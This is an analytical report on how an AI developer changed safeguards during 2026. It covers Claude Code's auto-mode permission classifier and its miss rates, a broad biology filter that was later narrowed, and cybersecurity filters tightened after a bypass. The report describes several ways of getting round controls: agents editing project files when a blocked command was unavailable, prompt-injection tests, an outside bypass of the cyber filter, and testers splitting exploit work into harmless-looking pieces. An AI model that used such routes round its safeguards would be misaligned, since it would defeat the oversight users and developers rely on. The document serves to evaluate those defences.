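The 17% miss rate is the most important figure and the least precise. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample may also be easier than real life, because Anthropic collected actions that an employee had rejected or that someone had flagged later, which excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

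In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. A user might have asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to overwrite its history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who bypass the approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

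### Harder tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because the classifier never sees edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the usual command wasn't available, agents sometimes edited such a file instead, with much the same effect.

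Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose cases that were hard to judge, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures from ordinary work. But vague requests are common in ordinary work too, and a user who makes many of them should expect a miss rate above Anthropic's 17%.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness, which is that a command's text may not reveal what it does. The same instruction to tidy up a project can delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. On 102 tasks in which a tool hid harmful behaviour, auto mode ended in harm 62.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval step. On 682 more varied tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. These comparisons are rough, because the researchers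 replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI and apparently used different software to run the agent that had no approval step.

Wu and colleagues also tried an alternative that runs each command in a sandbox first, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with it, harm fell to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden behaviour and 10.0% on the others. This seems a promising way to reduce misses without blocking more harmless commands, although it can't undo anything that has already left the sandbox.

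### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default was a study of 1,053 testers it hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

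Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same set. Anthropic published the totals and the figures for the two cases in which the tester and the classifier disagreed. Readers can calculate the figures for the two cases in which they agreed by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
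| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the human approval prompt alongside the classifier would have stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed. The testers would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

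The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but the study may exaggerate it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer whose company depends on the database would probably read the prompt more carefully. It is also unclear how well the testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as "developers" in the caption of its chart, which *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces.

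The commands were "clearly dangerous", which should have made them easier for both people and the classifier to catch. Real overreach tends to look like sensible problem-solving, and the classifier did worse on it in the launch tests. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. It also doesn't say how often this version of the classifier blocked the harmless commands in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic paid for the study, reported the results itself and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The study is strong evidence that people stop reading routine prompts, but weaker evidence of how well the classifier handles ordinary work.

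Data from real use also suggest that auto mode is safer than manual approval. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic compared only flagged sessions. If its system flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. The rate among all sessions would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

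Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project it was protecting. The improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier had not just learned to recognise particular examples.

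The evidence on prompt injection is less settled. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But attempts against the same models with no permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, a rate that would produce less than one success in 720 attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants independent confirmation of the injection result. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the project.

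### Making auto mode the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Administrators can turn it off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

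By then, Anthropic had offered auto mode as an option for almost five months, so it could study real use before changing the default for most people. But its evidence covered only some of the risks, and it published no limit on misses that auto mode had to meet first.

### Is it a relaxation at all?

Auto mode counts as a relaxation under the definition used for the other cases, because Anthropic deliberately replaced one control with another. Whether it made Claude Code less safe depends on what each user was doing before. For the quarter of sessions that started with the prompts bypassed, auto mode adds a check where there was almost none. For someone who approves everything by reflex, it replaces a control that did little in practice, much like the attention of Uber's test drivers.

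Auto mode is a looser control than manual approval by a careful reviewer, who can stop any file edit before it happens. Auto mode allows edits in the project folder without running the classifier on them. Version control makes most of these edits easy to undo, but only if someone notices the problem before the changed code runs. Users who read the approval prompts also learn what the agent is doing, which they can't learn from a silent check.

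A stronger objection is that Anthropic compared the classifier with a poor form of human review. People paid little attention partly because Claude Code asked them to approve so many harmless actions. With the sandbox on and 84% fewer prompts, they might have caught many more dangerous commands, as the testers' better results early in a session suggest. Anthropic has published no comparison of auto mode with a few well-chosen prompts inside a sandbox. The best system might have the classifier handle routine commands and people decide the few actions that could do lasting damage.

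Auto mode may also change how much people ask of the agent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In the study, testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, about an eighth as many. If people gave Claude eight times as much risky work as a result, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Each could also do more damage because Claude has more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier.

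Some experienced users choose between auto mode and manual approval depending on the task. Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's examples, so they are unlikely to include unhappy ones, but even these enthusiasts don't use auto mode for everything. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses it for all his coding but goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. Another, at the software company Gusto, checks each action himself when Claude is working on live infrastructure.

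## Claude Fable 5's biology filter: launched broad, then narrowed

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model to date, with a filter that sent most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Unlike Claude Code's permission prompts, which had interrupted every user a little, the filter hardly affected most people but made Fable 5 nearly useless to biologists. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported about 85% fewer fallbacks to the weaker model on biology. The change clearly helped people with everyday health and science questions. Its effect on risk is harder to judge without a miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that the filter fails to catch.

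### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough to release such a model publicly.

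Claude's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the next most capable model, and notified the user of the switch. Programmers who built on Fable 5 faced harsher treatment. Their requests failed with a stated reason unless they had set up a fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Anthropic was open about the biology filter, but it initially hid some limits on AI development work, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

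Even an open fallback can confuse people. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded each model switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so outside testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had just graded.

### What the filter blocked

Journalists soon found that the filter caught plainly harmless questions. beSpacific's *Anthropic’s Ambitious Claims Versus Reality* relays two that The Verge tried, "What are mitochondria?" and "Explain how mRNA vaccines work," both of which went to Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals adds questions about prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. It also reports that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, complained that the filter was firing on practically the first message of new Claude Code sessions.

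Anthropic gave a much milder account, saying that its safeguards on all topics together triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Both accounts can be true, because most people never ask Fable 5 about biology. If biologists ran 1% of sessions and the filter interrupted every one of them, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. Anthropic's figure fairly describes the disruption to its customers as a whole, but not to working biologists.

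The launch was also awkward because Anthropic had advertised the model's skill in exactly this field. It said that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported both the claim to a big lead in drug discovery and the backlash over rerouted questions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* later acknowledged that the company's most capable model still blocked life-science research tasks, and that the article's results came from a combination of Mythos and Opus models.

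### Why Anthropic started with a broad filter

Anthropic already had a much narrower biology filter, introduced in May 2025 to stop help with biological and chemical weapons. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company aimed to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic kept this filter for Fable 5 and added the broad one.

Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow filter alone because it had become more worried about well-funded groups that might use a model for dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus would still assemble properly. Doctors use this type of virus to deliver gene therapies, but someone could apply the same skill to a dangerous virus. Mythos 5 beat software built specifically to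 model proteins, even though Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

Anthropic's system card describes a more worrying result. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than every specialist team. The graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Access to the model seemed to have made up for the missing expertise, and Anthropic fears the same effect with weapons.

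Six teams is a very small sample, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for the successor model, and the specialists did slightly better, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But the graders still couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of team, so the repeat weakens the original result without overturning it.

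Anthropic sorts these dangers into two levels. It treats a model as having reached the lower level if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher level is for a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower level. It concluded that the model fell short of the higher one, but used a broad filter because it considered this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

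Anthropic estimated that building a more precise filter first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and chose to launch with a filter it knew would frustrate biologists. This was probably the better choice for users. If Anthropic had waited, everyone would have kept using Opus 4.8. The filter gave biologists that model anyway, but launching let everyone else use Fable 5.

Keeping a model from outside users is safer than releasing it behind a filter, because people can try to trick the filter. The tests Anthropic described at launch for such tricks mainly concerned cybersecurity.

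### How much weaker the fallback model is

Anthropic's system cards include scores on a multiple-choice virology test with images, which allow a rough comparison of the fallback models with Fable 5. Experts averaged 0.22 on the test.

| Model | Role | Original version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fallback at launch | 0.47 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fallback by August | 0.59 | 0.55 |
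| Claude Mythos 5 | Same model as Fable 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

At launch, a fallback meant a clear drop in virology knowledge. By August the drop had almost disappeared, because Opus 5 had caught up on this test. A student whose question triggered the filter now lost very little, but so did a malicious user, at least on this kind of question.

Anthropic justifies the fallback by saying that Opus 5 cannot help as much with advanced biology, which may well be right. Knowing facts about viruses is a small part of research, and Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Still, by September the company was describing even Mythos 5.1 as only modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in this area. Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as having reached the lower danger level.

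Protection against known weapons therefore has to come mainly from the narrow filter and the model's trained refusals, which still apply after a fallback. The broad filter is useful mostly against people who want help with original research. As the Opus models improve, the broad filter will inconvenience users less but also protect less.

### Training a filter from written rules

Both biology filters come from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what a classifier should allow and block. Anthropic's example rules allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention category that covers warfare agents such as sarin. An AI system writes many example conversations that follow or break the rules, and the classifier learns from them. Staff can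 change what the filter blocks by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real users to supply them.

The method worked well against attacks from the start. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports moderate drawbacks. The system refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

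The two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 refused only 0.050% of traffic. It used about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The refusal rates come from different periods and traffic, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. But false positives and computing use both fell a lot while the newer system also did better against attackers, which is good evidence that a developer can reduce false positives without accepting more misses.

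The broad filter has a harder task than the systems in those studies. Those systems had to recognise requests for help with weapons, which are nothing like a question about mitochondria. A filter on biological research also has to deal with requests that are identical whether the person is harmless or not, and no amount of training will enable a classifier to tell apart two people who send the same request. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and researchers developed captopril, a common blood-pressure drug, after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

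### The revision of 7 August

Anthropic first rewrote the filter's constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses the filter should allow. It then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. Staff produced new training examples from the revised text and retrained the classifier on them. Before releasing it, they checked that it allowed more harmless requests and still triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

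Patients, students and medical staff benefit most. Fable 5 can now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Anthropic relaxed the filter in several ways. It redrew the rules and trained a classifier that was better at applying them. Its diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving closer to the risky content, narrowing the safety margin. The retraining may have reduced misses, but the narrower margin gives up some protection against disguised requests.

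Anthropic also had commercial reasons to act. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### What fell by 85%

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two different ways. In August, it said that biology-related fallbacks as a whole had fallen by about 85% in its testing. When it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a category that excludes professional research.

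The difference could be large. Suppose that 30 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch came from professional research that the filter still blocks. If the September wording is accurate, about 10 of the other 70 would remain, and the total would have fallen by about 60%. The August wording could not be right in this case, because the total would fall by only 70% even if all the other fallbacks disappeared. It can be right only if such research made up no more than 15% of the fallbacks at launch.

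Under either wording, a virologist may have noticed no change. It is also impossible to tell from the percentage how often the new filter still interferes with ordinary questions. Anthropic has said it launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". If the old filter caught 95 in 100 harmless elementary questions, an 85% cut would leave about 14, or one in seven. If it caught only half of them, seven or eight would remain. Either result would be a great improvement for users, but one false alarm in seven questions would still be a lot.

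### Harmful requests the new filter may miss

Anthropic's assurance that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful content is vague. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%, and at 90% the filter would let through ten times as many harmful requests as at 99%.

The Fable 5.1 system card has a section on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests, but neither its table of contents nor the Fable 5 card's lists a similar section for biology. Anthropic could reasonably keep the test questions secret, since they might guide an attacker. Publishing an overall miss rate for each filter, old and new, would reveal much less and would let outsiders judge whether the revised filter misses more harmful requests.

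Attackers would probably have the best chance with a dangerous request that looks like one of the newly permitted uses. Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups know how to make dangerous work resemble ordinary research. A fair test of the new filter would include harmful requests disguised as clinical or classroom questions. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to withstand attempts to bypass them, but its August announcement includes no results from such a test.

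The added risk is probably small. Explaining a blood test gives little help to someone making a weapon, and the subjects of most concern remain blocked. The narrow weapons filter is also still in place. Anthropic also rewards people who report ways around the filters, monitors public forums and black markets for signs of such methods, and has plans for responding quickly when one appears.

Some of the remaining risk doesn't depend on how the filter is tuned. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. A filter also can't block requests that never pass through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers against biological weapons were not running on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. That gap closed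 before Fable 5's launch, but measuring the filter's miss rate would not have revealed it.

In June, before the revision, Anthropic estimated that the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons was low, though higher than for any of its previous models and very uncertain. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 also did not reach the higher danger level, and it kept the restrictions on research biology for Fable 5.1.

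### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic vets professionals through its Life Sciences Verification Program because the text of a request can't show why someone is asking. Vetted scientists get access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards, including those on cybersecurity, stay on. Members can also use Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful model families, with looser biology limits.

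The programme started later than Anthropic had expected, and it seems more cautious than the original plan. In June the company said that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By 1 September it had only just enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and it now described the safeguards as adjusted instead of removed. An adjusted filter can still block a request that no legitimate project would need, even if it comes from a stolen account or an untrustworthy member of staff.

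Anthropic had made exceptions before to its narrow weapons filter, letting some users work with models whose answers the classifiers didn't restrict. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

Manual checks of this kind are slow, and they favour established institutions such as large drug companies, which can easily prove what they do. Small start-ups and independent researchers may struggle to do so. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others, including some abroad. US export controls had earlier interrupted access to Mythos 5.

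The arrangement has continued with the next generation of models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the filter still sends many biology questions to less capable models, and teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as open to vetted organisations through the verification programmes. A scientist outside these programmes who wants help designing a molecule therefore still gets an answer from a weaker model, as in June.

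## Claude's cybersecurity filters: tightened after a bypass, then loosened by task and by user

Anthropic both tightened and loosened its cybersecurity filters during 2026. In April, programmers complained that the filter on Claude Opus 4.7 blocked ordinary work. Fable 5 launched in June with a stricter filter, which Anthropic tightened further after Amazon researchers found a way around it and the US government restricted the model. In September, the company loosened the filter for one task, searching for vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use to break into software). In October, it expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals looser limits. The September change probably added little risk. The safety of the vetting programme depends as much on protecting approved accounts as on choosing the right people.

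### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Users of Claude Code filed more than 30 public reports in April 2026 about filters blocking seemingly harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register. Such reports had risen sharply since October 2025. Some of the blocked material, such as exercises for a cybersecurity course, was similar to what the filter was meant to block. Other cases, such as a refusal to process prompts in Russian, are harder to explain. Some users already had Anthropic's approval for security work, but the filter did not take it into account when they used the company's service for programmers.

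Thirty reports can't show how often the filter made mistakes, because people who file public bug reports aren't a representative sample and nobody counted the requests that went through normally. The rise since October might partly reflect more users. But most people who hit a false positive probably rephrase the request or switch models without reporting it.

Cursor, a coding tool that passes its customers' requests to Claude and other models, replied on its support forum to a thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. The company said that the filters were noticeably stricter than on Opus 4.6 and that it was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. It advised customers to try another model or remove files that dealt with logins, encryption or networking, which nearly every web application has. Cursor gave no figures, but because it handles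 requests from many customers, its reply is better evidence of a widespread problem than the number of bug reports.

### What Fable 5's filter was meant to block

Anthropic made the safety margin much wider for Fable 5, as described earlier, and doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in launch testing the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks, although this test included no attempts to bypass them. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques and got no harmful answers to single questions.

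In July Anthropic published the rules behind the filter. The rules divide requests into four categories, two of which cover "dual-use" work that can help both attackers and defenders. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system, and a penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's filter in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Meant to block everything |
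| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Meant to block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allowed many requests but blocked "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Meant to allow |

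The rule on vulnerabilities must have been hard to apply. A request to check code for flaws looks the same whether the flaws are obvious or so subtle that only a top expert would notice them, so a filter that runs before the model has searched cannot tell which kind the model will find. This may be one reason the filter blocked so much low-risk work.

### The bypass and the export controls

Soon after Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it past the filter, and the model identified several vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended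 both models for everyone.

Export controls didn't fit the problem well, because Americans could use the bypass as easily as foreigners could. The order stopped Americans too only because Anthropic couldn't enforce it against foreigners alone.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, although that model has fewer cybersecurity safeguards than Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, ending what the CBS News article *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* called a "weekslong dispute". Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

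Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report. With this stricter filter in place, the government relaxed a limit on who could use the model. Most users were better off, since a stricter filter is much less disruptive than losing the model.

Other commitments besides the classifier may also have helped persuade the government. Anthropic promised it earlier access to powerful new models, as Quartz (2026) reported, and offered staff and computing power for joint research.

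### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained little from the answers Amazon obtained.

The comparison is less informative about what else the technique could have unlocked. Someone who can get Fable 5 to look for easy vulnerabilities might also get it to look for ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any abilities unique to its strongest models, but a convincing test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only those models can find, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe such a test.

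If Anthropic is right, the new classifier didn't add much protection either. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user gets much the same answer. The classifier would add more protection if the technique also worked on harder targets.

Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result for a known attack, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a new one. Attackers can also retry, and with a 1% miss rate, 100 independent attempts would give them a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts with similar wording are unlikely to be independent, however, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

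The company admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The company's own rules class debugging as benign, so some of these mistaken flags affected programmers who were not doing security research.

Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is useful, but this is Anthropic's summary of the result, and the praise also covers the version that Amazon had just bypassed. The researchers may have agreed that the bypass was minor, but that would make it less clear why the government restricted the models over it.

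### The September loosening

Anthropic first tried a simpler rule on another model, Claude Opus 5, which it released in July with permission to look for vulnerabilities in source code. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. On 1 September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same permission. It continued to block exploit writing, penetration testing, and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software.

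The new rule is easier for a filter to apply because a request usually shows whether the user has provided source code or a compiled program. Anthropic also argues that the rule favours defenders, who normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

Anthropic had signaled the change in June, when it told Axios that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them. But it did not loosen every limit. In July the company listed taking malware apart among harmless uses, but the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that filters might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for vetting. Users of the newer Opus 5.5 have also reported blocks on reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a compiled program works, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms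 new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*.

### How much of the 60% came from better accuracy

Anthropic said that the new safeguards in September produced 60% fewer false positives, and that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives, so the two figures would match only by coincidence or if nearly all interventions were false positives. The second figure is probably safer to use, because measuring it doesn't require judging whether each blocked request was harmless.

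Some of the reduction came from the new rule rather than a more accurate filter, but Anthropic hasn't published how much. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times. If 30 of those interventions stopped vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows, the filter would also have to avoid 30 of the other 70 to reach a 60% reduction, which would be a substantial improvement. If 60 had stopped such searches, the new rule would explain the entire reduction.

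Anthropic did test the filters on work that both sets of rules permitted. It took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each filter would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. The new permission can't directly explain the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because secure coding and patching were never forbidden.

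Allowing searches for vulnerabilities may still indirectly account for some of the drop in false positives. Fixing a vulnerability looks a lot like searching for one, so while searching was forbidden, the filter needed a safety margin that covered a lot of repair work. Once Anthropic allowed searching, it no longer needed that part of the margin. Anthropic says the revised policy helped it reduce false positives on defensive work. The filter could therefore block fewer harmless requests without having become better at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

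A better classifier should also miss few harmful requests. Fable 5.1's filter caught essentially all the prohibited and high-risk requests in Anthropic's test. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 calls to get help with tasks such as encrypting a victim's files, and could go back and try a different approach whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5 did.

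These results suggest that Anthropic removed many false positives without weakening protection against the attacks it still forbids. It also published much more about misses here than it did for its biology filter. But the results don't show whether the classifier improved or the old margin was wider than necessary. To find out, Anthropic would need a matched comparison like the one Cunningham and colleagues made, with the old and new filters set to catch the same share of harmful requests. A test set on which the filter catches everything is too easy for that comparison.

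### Whether vulnerability searches add risk

Searches for vulnerabilities in source code no longer count as harmful, so none of these tests measures the risk of allowing them. A better guide to that risk is how much the model adds to what people could already do. Anthropic's tests of the models without safeguards show a clear difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
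|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in open-source software (share of trials) | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Took full control of the program in the same test (number of successes) | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Wrote a working exploit for known flaws in the Firefox browser (250 trials) | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

On this evidence, the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is much better than Opus 5 at writing exploits but no better at finding vulnerabilities, which anyone could already use Opus 5 to do. Allowing vulnerability searches while blocking exploits therefore still restricts the new model where it is most dangerous. However, the open-source test may not be sensitive enough to show a difference on the subtlest vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had most wanted to block in July.

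The comparison also depends on what Anthropic itself releases. Its July rules allowed searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find. Later that month it released Opus 5, which raised the standard for what was widely available. If a developer compares each relaxation only with its own previous one, every step can look harmless while the total risk grows. Comparing the model with other companies' models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, partly avoids this problem.

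The distinction between source code and compiled programs has weaknesses too. Anyone, including attackers, can download the source code of open-source software, and volunteers with little time for security maintain much of it. And a company that wants to check software it has bought may have only the compiled version. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source projects, which should help some maintainers find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do.

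Permitted answers can contribute to an attack, as a contractor's test showed. Trajectory Labs, which also tested Claude Code's auto mode, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical parts.

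Each request to Fable 5.1 in these four cases was within the rules, so a count of forbidden requests that got through would not include them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help. That prediction is plausible for well-documented vulnerabilities, and running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test it.

Other testers had even less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to only two, both dual-use. With no successes in 100 harmful questions, its true success rate on such questions is probably below about 3%.

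### The Cyber Verification Program

In its July rules, Anthropic noted that a penetration tester differs from a criminal only in context, meaning who is doing the work and who has authorised it. Anthropic said it would block such work on Fable 5 until it could better restrict access to "known good actors". Its vetting programme already had a single level of access, which gave approved users looser limits on the Opus and Sonnet models. In October it introduced three levels, which also include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

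| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Security teams, maintainers of open-source software, individual researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards | Penetration-testing firms and organisations' own teams of authorised attackers | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Penetration tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
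| Maximum number of users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

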